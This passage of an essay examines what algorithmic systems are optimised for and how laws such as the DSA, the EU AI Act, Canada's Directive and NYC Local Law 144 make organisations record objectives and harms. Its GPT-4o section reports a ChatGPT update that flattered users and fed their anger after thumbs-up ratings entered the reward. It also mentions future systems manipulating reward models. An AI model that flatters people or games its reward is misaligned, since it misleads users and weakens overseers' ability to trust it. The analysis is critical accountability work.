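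Gauthier and colleagues, by contrast, found that X's algorithm had no effect on hostility between parties. The findings are compatible, because Gauthier's team compared the algorithm with a chronological feed, which also contains plenty of hostility, while the other two teams compared existing feeds with ones they had designed. The experiments better support the claim that a platform could lower hostility by changing its ranking than the claim that engagement ranking created it. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports that rewarding engagement and personalising the ranking together increased polarisation, but in a controlled experiment outside any real platform.

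Companies can also add better signals to the reward. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports a seven-day trial on a short-video platform in which a model that also learned from questionnaires raised both reported satisfaction and watch time. A week is too short to reveal a pattern like the one in the table, where the first month looked fine. A company that plans for the long term may still be serving its own interests. Netflix optimises for plays and thumbs ratings as proxies for member retention, according to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026). But a member can stay for years while wishing she watched less.

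### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chatbots also learn from ratings. After a language model has learned to predict text, its developer has it answer prompts and trains it further with reward signals that score the answers. This process produced a badly flawed update to GPT‑4o, the model behind ChatGPT when OpenAI released the update in April 2025. The updated model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse, behavior that researchers call sycophancy.

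Within days, OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. On 2 May, it described the mechanism in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including one that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward signal. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made things worse because people sometimes reward agreement. It called this an early assessment and did not say how much each change contributed.

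OpenAI's checks before launch missed the sycophancy. Results on its standard behaviour tests looked good, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. A trial with a small number of users also looked good, but its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal OpenAI had just added to the reward. A model trained on such ratings will tend to score well on them, so the trial was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

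Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each model before release, said the new model felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a few people's impressions. It released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before launches and treat behaviour problems as grounds to block a release, even when user trials look good.

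### Reward Reports

Gilbert and colleagues designed a six-section document called a Reward Report, which might have made some of this visible earlier. Each report states what a system is optimising for and why, and its authors revise it for as long as the system runs.

| Section | What the developer records |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system; the dates on which this reward applies; a contact; further reading |
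| Optimization intent | The goal, and why learning suits it better than fixed rules; the metrics in the reward; the oversight metrics outside it; known failures |
| Institutional interface | Whose role the system takes over; who else has an interest; what explanations it gives; how people can contest its decisions |
| Implementation | How the designers built the reward and weighted its parts; what the system observes and does; how they measure it; the algorithm; the flow of data; limitations; engineering tricks |
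| Evaluation | The test environment; the results before launch; how far they apply to real use; the standards the system must meet |
| System maintenance | How often the developer will revisit the report; events that force an earlier review; a dated log of changes |

The oversight metrics are perhaps the most useful entry. The developer monitors these measures but deliberately leaves them out of the reward, and must explain why in the report. A measure that the system isn't optimized to raise is less exposed to Goodhart's law. For a news feed, one such metric could be the share of clicks that readers later regret. The log of changes is almost as useful, since last year's description of the reward may be wrong today.

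One worked example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022. Users could flag replies as biased or inappropriate, and Meta planned to use these flags in later updates. Gilbert and colleagues worked with Meta's designers to assemble a report from the published documents. The report raised questions that a description of the model alone would not prompt: which metrics count as success, how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would make the designers take it offline, and who could veto its public operation.

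Under the format that Gilbert and colleagues proposed, a report on GPT‑4o would have needed a new entry in April 2025 for the signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The section on known failures would have been a natural place to write that people often reward agreement. Whoever filled in the oversight metrics might then have noticed that none of them measured sycophancy, or might have missed it. Gilbert and colleagues worked through examples, but they did not test whether developers who use the format make better decisions.

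### What the law makes companies disclose

The European Union's Digital Services Act, the main EU law on online platforms, requires less. Under Article 27, a platform that recommends content must explain the "main parameters" of its recommender system in plain language in its terms and conditions. These must include the criteria that matter most in choosing what a user sees and the reasons for their relative importance. The platform must also describe any options users have for changing the parameters. The smallest companies are exempt.

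Article 27 overlaps with a few entries in a Reward Report, chiefly the metrics in the reward and their weighting. It does not require oversight metrics, known failures, test results or a history of changes. A platform could truthfully write that it ranks posts by how likely the user is to interact with them, and a reader would learn about as much as from the invented city's statement that its software detects fraud. Article 27 also does not cover the reward a developer uses to train a chatbot.

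The EU's AI Act comes closer for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. The developer must keep up-to-date technical documentation that includes what the model is designed to optimise for. Regulators can request this documentation, but the developer does not have to publish it.

### Would disclosure help?

The GPT‑4o case largely supports the complaint that disclosure constrains nobody. OpenAI had already published its Model Spec, a statement of how its models should behave, which discouraged sycophancy. It released a sycophantic model anyway, and concluded afterwards that "stating our goals isn't enough on its own". But the Spec described the behaviour OpenAI wanted, not the reward that caused the problem, which OpenAI described only after the rollback. OpenAI also admitted that it had explained too little about the changes in its release notes. If it had announced beforehand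 that ratings were now part of the reward, outside researchers would have known what to test for, though they still could not have stopped the launch. A Reward Report can name events that force a review, such as a metric crossing a threshold, and this constrains the developer if somebody else can enforce it.

Companies also say that their objectives are trade secrets, but naming the signals evidently didn't ruin Netflix or Twitter. Netflix's proxies appear in published research. Twitter released the source code for its ranking in 2023, so Milli and colleagues could report that it used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replies and staying on a tweet for two minutes. The exact weights are more sensitive, partly because spammers would exploit them, which is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. A company could publish the signals in order of importance and give the weights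 to a regulator. It shouldn't be allowed to keep the weights from everyone, since according to OpenAI, the problem was the balance between signals.

The hardest objection concerns rewards that nobody wrote down. Developers often ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and use its scores as the reward. This reward model is a very large set of fitted numbers, without a written description of which answers score highly. The developer can still disclose who the raters were, what they were asked, and how much weight the model's score gets relative to other signals.

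The developer can also test the reward model directly. It could write pairs of answers that differ in one respect, such as whether they correct a user's mistake or go along with it, and publish how often the model scores each kind higher. The tests might reveal preferences the developer did not know about, such as for length or flattery, but they would find only what somebody thought to look for. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warns that more capable systems may one day actively manipulate the reward model, in which case patterns measured on weaker systems may not hold. The developer would have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the reward model or the system trained on it, and enter the new results in the log.

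## Which harms are measured and which are left out

Developers who publish every test result have still chosen which effects to test for, and so have agencies that assess software before using it. A system can do well on every effect they measure and still seriously harm people through effects they left out.

### Impacts as stand-ins for harm

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue that companies, assessors and regulators construct an impact when they agree on something they can measure and act on. The impact is real, but it is a proxy for harm, much as health care costs were a proxy for patients' needs. Harm depends on a person's circumstances, but an impact has to be a standard measure that applies to everyone.

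Environmental assessors estimate a project's impact on a river as the difference between how polluted the river will be if the project goes ahead and how polluted it will be otherwise. Metcalf and colleagues point out that the harms include illness, inedible crops and the loss of clean water to enjoy, none of which the assessment measures. To connect a pollutant to a child's trouble at school, assessors need a chemist who knows how it moves through groundwater, a clinician who knows what it does to the body and a psychologist who knows how exposure affects learning.

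Proxies also have advantages. For example, a regulator can act on a pollution reading before anyone falls ill. Metcalf and colleagues accept that assessors need proxies, but want assessors to choose ones as close as possible to the harm and to keep checking how well they match it. They doubt a company will do this if it judges its own assessment, because it may gradually define the impacts to suit itself.

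The impacts described in Facebook's 2018 assessment of Myanmar poorly reflected the harm people suffered. The conflict there had driven about 650,000 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh, and critics accused Facebook of playing a key role. The consultants assessed effects on internationally recognised human rights. They reported, for instance, that Facebook might fail to remove accounts used to incite violence. According to Metcalf and colleagues, they never mentioned the refugee crisis, and they mentioned genocide only twice, both times when discussing something helpful Facebook had done or could do. They had followed the UN's guidelines faithfully, so more diligent consultants might have written much the same report. The report did help persuade Facebook to remove accounts linked to Myanmar's military.

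### Five kinds of harm and 791 measures

In 2023 Renee Shelby and colleagues sorted the harms of algorithmic systems into five kinds. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, used the list to find out which harms computer scientists measure. They searched the computing literature, mostly from 2017 to 2023, for ways to measure whether an AI system meets ethical principles such as fairness and privacy. They found 791 measures in 257 papers and matched each one to the harm it was meant to warn of.

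| Kind of harm | What happens | Example | Share of measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system reinforces the low standing of a social group | An image search for chief executives returns almost only men | 13.1% |
| Allocative | People lose money, resources or opportunities | A bank's software refuses more loans to one ethnic group | 25.0% |
| Quality of service | A system works worse for some groups | A face-recognition service makes most of its mistakes on dark-skinned women | 6.7% |
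| Interpersonal | Relations between people suffer, or people lose privacy, control or well-being | Someone identifies a patient in a supposedly anonymous data set | 29.2% |
| Social system | Society as a whole suffers | A forged video misleads voters before an election | 25.9% |

The shares make the coverage look broader than it is. All 205 measures of social-system harm concern either how well people can understand a system or how much energy and other resources it uses. None covers cultural, economic or political damage, so none would measure the harm from the forged video in the table. Nearly half of the interpersonal measures concern privacy, and none covers violence that technology makes easier, such as stalking.

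Most measures also leave out how people interact with the system. Some 57% examine the model, 43% its output and 25% people's interaction with it (some measures count more than once). Among measures of allocative harm, the kind most relevant to welfare, only 7% examine interaction. One typical measure counts how often a language model completes a sentence offensively, but not how the sentence affects readers. Rismani and colleagues found no case of researchers tracing a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced. Only 27% of the measures came with a criterion for telling a good result from a bad one.

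The review covers what computer scientists publish, which may differ from what companies and agencies use. Welfare advisers and sociologists may know a great deal about these harms but publish elsewhere. The researchers also had to use judgement in matching measures to harms, since many measures fit more than one kind of harm.

### Developers' lists and the incident record

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, compared the risks that developers write down with harms that reached the news. In July 2024 they collected 461,181 model cards (the documents developers publish with their models) from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Only 14% had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections had no real content, usually because the developer had left the template blank. The remaining sections contained 37,401 mentions of risk, which the researchers reduced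 to 2,863 distinct risks.

The study measured harms using 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile from news reports. A language model sorted the incidents and the risks developers mentioned into the same seven categories. Bias and toxic content made up 44% of the developers' mentions and 27% of the incidents, while technical failures made up 37% of the mentions and 24% of the incidents. Malicious use, such as fraud with forged videos, made up 4% of the mentions but 22% of the incidents.

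In a repository of 967 risks from academic researchers' publications, malicious use made up 17%, much closer to its share of incidents than it was in developers' mentions. But socioeconomic and environmental harm made up 18% of the repository, compared with 4% of incidents and less than 2% of developers' mentions.

The incident shares are not a reliable measure of how harm is distributed, because they depend on what journalists report. A theft that uses a forged video against a named victim makes a good news story. Rao and colleagues note that systemic harms are slower and harder to trace, so journalists are less likely to report them. The 4% share for economic harm could mean that such harm is rare or that it seldom makes the news. Hugging Face also hosts mostly language models, whereas the incidents involve other systems too, such as a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray.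 The gap in malicious use is wide enough that developers probably do neglect that risk, but the database can't show which harms both developers and journalists miss.

### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the covid-19 pandemic. It pays adults with little or no income R370 a month, or about US$23. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checks each application automatically against government databases, such as tax and unemployment insurance records. It also asks banks how much money the applicant received that month. The current income limit is R624.

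The check counted deposits as income, but legal scholar Mark Gaffley points out in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that a deposit might be a loan or money the applicant is holding for someone else.

Gaffley also writes that the grant reached 16 million people at first and 5.6 million by 2022, and links the fall to the digital process. Both figures appear in the High Court of South Africa's judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), but they are not comparable. The 16 million are all the people who benefited in the grant's initial stages, while the 5.6 million are approvals in April 2022. There were 10.9 million approvals in March 2022, so approvals roughly halved in a month.

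Even that fall had several possible causes. New rules in April 2022 required people to apply online, let the bank check override the databases when the two conflicted, and lowered the income limit from R595 to R350. SASSA had been checking applicants against banks and databases since 2020, so these totals don't show how many people lost the grant because of the automated checks. The government raised the limit to R624 after a legal challenge, and in March 2023 SASSA approved 8.3 million applications.

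The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court in 2023. In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala ruled that the online-only application was irrational and that the bank and database checks were unlawful, according to Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026). He agreed that a publicly funded programme needs safeguards, but said they must be reasonable and fair. He also wrote that the online application had an "ulterior purpose" and reduced the number of people who took up the grant.

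The National Treasury denies any such purpose and says the checks exclude fraudsters and people who don't qualify. The Department of Social Development has called the bank check one of its most accurate tools (Daily Maverick, 2026). In August 2026, the department's lawyer told the Supreme Court of Appeal that staff could never do by hand what the online system does for 15 million people a month, and that payments would halt if the court changed the method (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). By 25 November, when the grant had about 8 million recipients, the court had still not ruled (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*), so the High Court's findings could still be overturned.

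### How harms drop out of the count

Agencies usually know much more about the people they serve than about those they turn away. In March 2022 SASSA approved 10.9 million of 15.8 million applications, or 69%. In April it approved 5.6 million of 8.1 million, again 69%, so the approval rate alone did not show that 5.3 million fewer people were approved. Some of the people who no longer applied presumably had incomes above the new limit, but others may have had no way to apply online, and SASSA has no refusal to record when someone never applies. Campaigners say that about 14% of eligible people lack internet access, according to SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026).

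Refused applicants at least leave a record, but it may only repeat the original mistake. The rules that the High Court examined barred them from submitting new evidence on appeal, and the government conceded that this was too narrow. The campaigners' lawyer told the appeal court that people file about a million appeals a month and that 99% fail. That failure rate is weak evidence that the refusals were correct, because the High Court had found that appeals relied on the same flawed verification and so would tend to uphold mistaken refusals as well as correct ones.

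Organisations also overlook costs that fall on someone else. A man who loses the grant might eat at his sister's house, and she might then fall behind on her rent. SASSA would record only that it had paid one grant fewer. Its finances can improve as the harm grows. The Treasury cut the grant's budget from R44 billion to R36 billion after approvals fell. In SABC News' *IEJ says SRD grant income assessment is exclusionary* (2026), the campaigners' lawyer says the government has never spent the whole budget. An official could take the unspent money as a sign that everyone in need had received help.

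Some harm appears only after the assessment is over. Metcalf and colleagues give the example of lead exposure, which regulators permitted at levels that researchers later linked to cognitive and behavioural effects in children. An assessor who visited a site in the meantime would have found it within the limit. Similarly, hunger in early childhood might affect a child's schooling years later, but a grant agency does not collect school results.

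Other harms are so diffuse that nobody can trace a particular injury to the system. In the news-feed experiments, people's feelings towards the opposing party changed so little that few would have noticed, and none could have proved that the feed was the cause. The experimenters could detect the change only by comparing whole groups, but a change that small might still matter across an electorate. An assessor who counts only proven injuries to named people will not record it.

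Some harms are also left out because other things are more convenient to measure. Rismani and colleagues note that people often choose measures that are convenient, familiar or built into an available tool. A bank can report the month's deposits automatically, but finding out why the money arrived takes a conversation. Approvals are easier to count than people who have received their money. The Institute for Economic Justice says that SASSA fails to pay 10 to 15% of approved beneficiaries each month, but a count of approvals includes these unpaid people.

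These omissions tend to affect the same people. Someone without a phone is more likely to be missing from the application data, to depend on relatives and to have no lawyer who can prove what caused her losses. Metcalf and colleagues say it is "no accident" that impact assessments are least likely to count harm to those who suffer most, since those people have the least power over the assessment.

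### Better fraud detection, more wrongful refusals

Nobody has published a reliable count of the eligible people the South African checks refused. A university research unit suggested in 2021 that SASSA was wrongly rejecting 35% of eligible claimants, or 4.5 million of 13 million. It based this estimate on how often people change jobs and on talks with officials, who revealed that the unemployment data was one to two years old. The campaigners' lawyer cited sources that put the figure as high as 33%. Both estimates are plausible, but neither comes from a review of actual refusals.

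An invented example shows why the usual fraud statistics would not reveal such a problem. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 applications for a R370 grant, including 5,000 from ineligible people, and replaces a lenient check with a strict one that treats any deposit as income. A confusion table of the results compares each decision with the applicant's true status.

| | Old check: refused | Old check: paid | New check: refused | New check: paid |
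|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible (5,000) | 3,000 | 2,000 | 4,500 | 500 |
| Eligible (95,000) | 1,900 | 93,100 | 9,500 | 85,500 |

The agency's fraud-detection rate is the share of ineligible applicants it refuses, though in reality some of them would have made honest mistakes. The strict check raises this rate from 60% (3,000 of 5,000) to 90% (4,500 of 5,000). It also raises the wrongful-exclusion rate, the share of eligible applicants refused, from 2% (1,900 of 95,000) to 10% (9,500 of 95,000). The strict check therefore refuses 1,500 more ineligible people and 7,600 more eligible ones, about five eligible people for each additional ineligible one.

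The monthly bill falls by about R3.4 million, and 84% of that saving is money the agency should have paid to eligible people.

The agency sees only the columns, because it doesn't know who is truly eligible. If its auditors examine only the payments, they will find that the share going to ineligible people has fallen from 2.1% to 0.6%. Suppose 1,000 of the wrongly refused people appeal, the agency runs the same check again, and 99% of the appeals fail. Its records will then show ten wrongful refusals, when there were actually 9,500.

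A supporter of the strict check could argue that a wrongful payment is worse than a wrongful refusal, since fraud can undermine public support for the whole programme. To justify this change, she would have to consider a wrongful payment more than five times worse. She could also look for a check that reduces both errors, perhaps by asking applicants what a deposit was for before refusing them. But the agency can't make either case without an estimate of the bottom row.

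### Can an agency measure every harm?

Officials may object that they would never pay anyone if they had to measure every harm first, and in an emergency this objection is serious. The South African government set up the grant quickly in May 2020, and a year of research beforehand would have left people without food. Measurement can also be intrusive, because researchers have to ask refused applicants about their debts and meals to learn how they survive.

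But some of the most useful measurements are cheap, and an agency can make them while it keeps paying. In the invented example, an independent reviewer could examine a random sample of 400 of the 14,000 refusals. She would find that about 68% of the people were eligible, with a margin of error of roughly five percentage points, which is more than enough to show that something was wrong.

The sample would still miss people who never applied. To look for them, the agency could compare the number of recipients with an estimate of everyone who qualifies. South Africa's government estimated that 18.3 million people of eligible age had incomes below the limit, so the 8.3 million approvals in March 2023 covered only about 45% of them. Some of the other 10 million may not have wanted the grant, but the gap was large enough to justify investigating.

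The objection is stronger against measures that cannot affect any decision. Nearly three-quarters of the 791 measures had no stated criterion, and adding ten of them to a report might give officials more to read without giving them any reason to act. Assessors would do better to measure a few severe harms, say what results would be unacceptable, and describe the remaining harms in words, explaining why nobody measured them.

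Those descriptions could also help with the opposite worry, that measuring some harms draws attention away from the rest. Metcalf and colleagues warn that an assessment can look comprehensive and so hide the harms it omits. Their lead example is good evidence of false reassurance, since limits that were too high made harmful exposure look acceptable. But it doesn't show that children would have been safer without any limits.

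Face recognition is a better test of whether measuring one harm crowds out attention to others. Gender Shades found that commercial services were least accurate on dark-skinned women. A follow-up found significantly less bias in the services Gender Shades had audited than in others, which suggests that the measurement helped. However, greater accuracy does not help people who avoid protests for fear of face recognition. If the companies neglected this harm, the follow-up cannot show whether they did so because they were busy correcting error rates or had neglected it all along, because it measured only error rates. To test for crowding out, researchers would have to track how much attention a company gives to unmeasured harms before and after it adopts a new measure.

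An agency can guard against the risk by asking the people it refuses what happened to them. The South African campaigners submitted 79 testimonies to the High Court, including some from people who had no smartphone and some from people SASSA had refused because it treated other money as income. That is too few to show how common these problems were, but SASSA could have used the testimonies to decide what to look for in a random sample of refusals.

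## What the law requires an impact assessment to record

An agency is more likely to look for a harm if the law makes it record what it finds. Canadian federal departments must complete a scored questionnaire before they automate a decision. Under Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, public bodies and some companies will have to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to commission a bias audit of their hiring software. Colorado passed a law imposing a broad assessment duty in 2024 and replaced that law in 2026.

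| | Objective | Harms | Mitigation | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Reasons for automating; performance targets | Effects on rights, health, income and more, and how reversible they are | 41 scored questions | More safeguards and a more senior approval |
| EU, Article 27 | How the organisation will use the system, given its intended purpose | Specific risks to the groups affected | Human oversight; plans for complaints and for harm that occurs | The organisation files the result with a regulator |
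| New York City | Nothing | Differences in selection by sex and by race or ethnicity | Nothing | The employer publishes the result |
| Colorado, 2024 (replaced) | Purpose; performance metrics | Risks of discrimination | Steps to reduce those risks | The organisation reports any discrimination it discovers to the attorney general |

None of the four specifies an assessment result that would bar a system from going ahead, although US federal agencies must discontinue high-impact AI that does not meet minimum safeguards.

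### Canada's scored questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers software that makes an administrative decision about a client or helps an official make one. A senior official must complete an algorithmic impact assessment and publish the results before the system goes into use.

In the May 2026 edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, officials answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk points add up to a raw impact score, R. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, which means 62 of the 77, may deduct 15% from R:

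current score = R with 61 mitigation points or fewer, and 0.85 × R with 62 or more

The current score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system at one of four levels. The table gives the main consequences of each level in the 2023 version of the Directive.

| Level | Score | Typical effects of the decision | Who makes the final decision | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | The software may | None |
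| II | 26–50% | Likely reversible and short-term | The software may | None |
| III | 51–75% | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A human | The department's most senior official |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | A human | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

Suppose a federal department bought the invented city's benefit software and gave it a raw score of 98 out of 169 (58%). With 61 mitigation points, the score would stay at 98 and the system would be at Level III. A 62nd point would lower the score to 83.3 (49%), which is Level II. The department could then let the software suspend payments without a human decision, and would no longer need its most senior official to approve the system.

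Some credit for mitigation makes sense, since a well-protected system is less dangerous. But the deduction is all or nothing, and here it removes two of the strongest protections. The department could also earn the deduction without consulting anyone, because consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 points.

The scoring does not always match the definitions of the levels. Level IV decisions are defined as ones that tend to have irreversible effects, but a system's level depends on its total points, which also cover many other things. The 20 questions about impact carry at most 52 points. A system with the worst possible answer to every one of them, and no points elsewhere, would score 31% and land at Level II. Questions about data carry 55 points, and without any of those a system cannot score above 67%, so it cannot reach Level IV. These are extreme cases, because a system that can do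 someone severe and lasting harm will usually get points for its data and design as well. The Treasury Board could still rule them out by placing any system with irreversible effects at Level III or above, whatever its total.

Officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is prudent for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But on risk questions, a department that has never studied how long a wrongful suspension affects a family will get a lower risk score than one that has found the effects last for years.

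The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* includes an assessment of a machine-learning model for managing the employment insurance workload. The model received 30 points for risk and 29 for mitigation. Its mitigation score was too low for the deduction, but its risk score was already low enough for Level I. The department therefore needed no peer review and did not have to tell clients that it was using the model. It reported that officers recalculate a file if the client inquires about it. This safeguard would work better if clients had been told about the model, since those who don't know about it have less reason to inquire.

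The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed requiring notice at every level and requiring departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff override the software. The government has probably adopted at least part of this draft, because the current tool refers to a second reporting duty that appears in the draft but not in the 2023 version.

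The questionnaire comes closer to recording the objective than the older impact assessments did. Officials must explain why they want to automate the decision, what benefits they expect for clients and the department, and how the system should perform against its targets. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, in *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, had listed reasons for automation among the Directive's challenges. But the Secretariat's summary of the questions does not mention the data column a model predicts or the supplier's fee.

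The Directive also excludes a good deal of government software. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it applies to about 97 institutions, but not to the Canada Revenue Agency or to national security systems. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt until a department significantly modifies them. Retraining a model counts as a significant modification only if it significantly changes what the model can do or how it works. This is sensible for routine updates, but a learning system can change its behaviour through many small updates, none of which would require a new assessment.

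### Article 27 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems, from deployers, which use them. Most duties for high-risk systems fall on providers, but Article 27 applies to deployers because the danger posed by the same software can depend on where it is used.

Article 27 covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Credit software that only detects financial fraud and systems for managing critical infrastructure are exempt. A private employer that screens job applicants has no duty under the article, although its software is high-risk.

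Before first using the system, the deployer must describe the process in which it will use the system, how often, and for how long. It must identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific risks of harm to each. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and what it will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. It must then file the results with the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the act, and update them when they go out of date.

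The objective a system is designed to optimise is mostly recorded outside the impact assessment, in technical documentation for regulators. Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to record it there, and developers of general-purpose models must do the same. The hypothetical city could therefore complete its Article 27 assessment without seeing the objective.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. Parliament adopted the change on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, according to Matheson's *The AI Digital Omnibus* (2026), a law firm's summary. High-risk systems in areas such as welfare, credit and policing now have until 2 December 2027, which is also the date for Article 27. AI in regulated products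 such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028, but Article 27 doesn't cover those products.

The act will apply to a high-risk system already in use on that date only if somebody significantly changes its design. Public authorities must still bring their older systems into compliance by 2 August 2030, but banks have no such deadline. A bank that starts using a system to score borrowers in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design might never have to assess it under Article 27.

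Under the Omnibus, deployers may also refer to, or copy in, the relevant parts of the data protection impact assessment that EU privacy law already requires, which saves work where the two assessments overlap. But a privacy assessment starts from the handling of personal data, and an agency can handle a claimant's data lawfully and still wrongly stop her rent money. The act's AI Office must provide a questionnaire template, possibly with an automated tool, so that deployers can comply "in a simplified manner", but the Omnibus sets no deadline for the template.

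Russo Botero and Scott (2025), in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act*, warn that a simplified form could encourage a "tick box culture". They object that Article 27 covers only some high-risk systems, does not require advice from experts or the people affected, and does little to make the assessments public. They want deployers to discuss each system with those people, justify their decisions in writing, and keep open the option of not deploying it.

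Their point about publicity is strongest for private companies, because public authorities must enter a summary of their findings in an EU database. The entries for policing and migration are closed to the public. Even a summary can matter when little else is public. Catalonia's prison service has used software called RisCanvi since 2009 to help predict whether prisoners will reoffend, and Russo Botero and Scott report that prisoners received no information about the process or its consequences. Journalists and outside researchers uncovered much of what the public now knows about it.

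A deployer that finds serious risks must say what it will do if they materialise, but Article 27 doesn't forbid it to proceed or require it to seek permission when it files the form. Article 27 is also not on the act's list of duties that carry EU-wide maximum fines, so the penalty for skipping the assessment depends on the member state.

### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires one calculation instead of a broad assessment. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor divides the rate at which the tool selects people from each group by the rate for the group selected most often, which gives the group's impact ratio. If the tool selects 40% of men and 24% of women, the impact ratio for women is 24 ÷ 40 = 0.6.

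US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.6 must publish the figure and tell candidates about the tool, but may keep using it. The audit does not cover age or disability, or test whether the tool picks people who can do the job.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues tested compliance by having student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The duty applies only if an employer's tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and each employer judges that for itself. An outsider therefore can't tell whether each of the 373 employers without an audit report uses no such tool, has decided that its tool doesn't count, or is ignoring the law.

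The city's enforcement has done little to settle the question. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller found that the city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. State auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied largely on complaints and had received two. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline never reached the department. Complaints might be few even if the helpline worked perfectly, because rejected candidates rarely know that software ranked them.

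Employers also have an incentive to decide that the law doesn't apply to them. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue the employer for discrimination, and an employer can avoid publishing anything by calling its tool a minor aid. A first fine is at most $500, far less than a discrimination suit would cost.

### Colorado's change of course

Colorado's 2024 act went much further than New York's, but legislators delayed it until June 2026 and then replaced it with SB 26-189. The 2024 act would have required deployers of high-risk systems in hiring, housing, lending, health care and other fields to assess each system every year and after any substantial modification. Each assessment would have had to state the system's purpose, its data and outputs, the metrics used to judge its performance, any foreseeable risk of discrimination and the steps taken against it, and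 how the deployer would monitor the system after launch.

The replacement appears to drop the assessment, along with the general duty to take reasonable care against discrimination. It appears to keep protections for individuals, such as notice that software is involved, an explanation of an adverse decision, and a chance to correct the data and ask for human review. These rights may help a rejected tenant more than a document in a landlord's files would. But she can contest only her own case. Some wrongs are visible only in totals, like the pattern of stops under New York's stop-and-frisk policy, and without an assessment nobody has to calculate those totals.

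### Early reflection and later learning

All these assessments depend on what the organisation that wants to use the system knows and is willing to report. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Selbst expects companies' incentives to undermine one of an assessment's two purposes more than the other. The first is to make developers think about social effects while they can still change the design cheaply. The second is to leave a record of what they decided and why, so that regulators can hold them to account and legislators can write better rules.

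Selbst thinks the first purpose will be difficult to achieve in the short term, because companies want to make a profit and avoid liability, and an engineer who writes down a risk may be creating evidence for a future plaintiff. Outside assessors may come to share these incentives, since they need the industry's goodwill. The second purpose is more robust because it does not need full compliance. The public knows so little about how companies design these systems that even incomplete records would add to its knowledge. Selbst also hopes that the habit of documenting their work will gradually make companies more willing to answer for their systems. He recommends that regulators ask for information at points where developers already pause to document or test their work.

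In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal puts more trust in measures from within industry. She argues that reformers should look to codes of conduct, companies' own impact statements and whistleblower protection, because legislators have been reluctant to act and companies know far more than the public. Whistleblower protection could strengthen Selbst's scheme by helping employees who know that an assessment is false to correct the record, which a regulator cannot do from the form alone.

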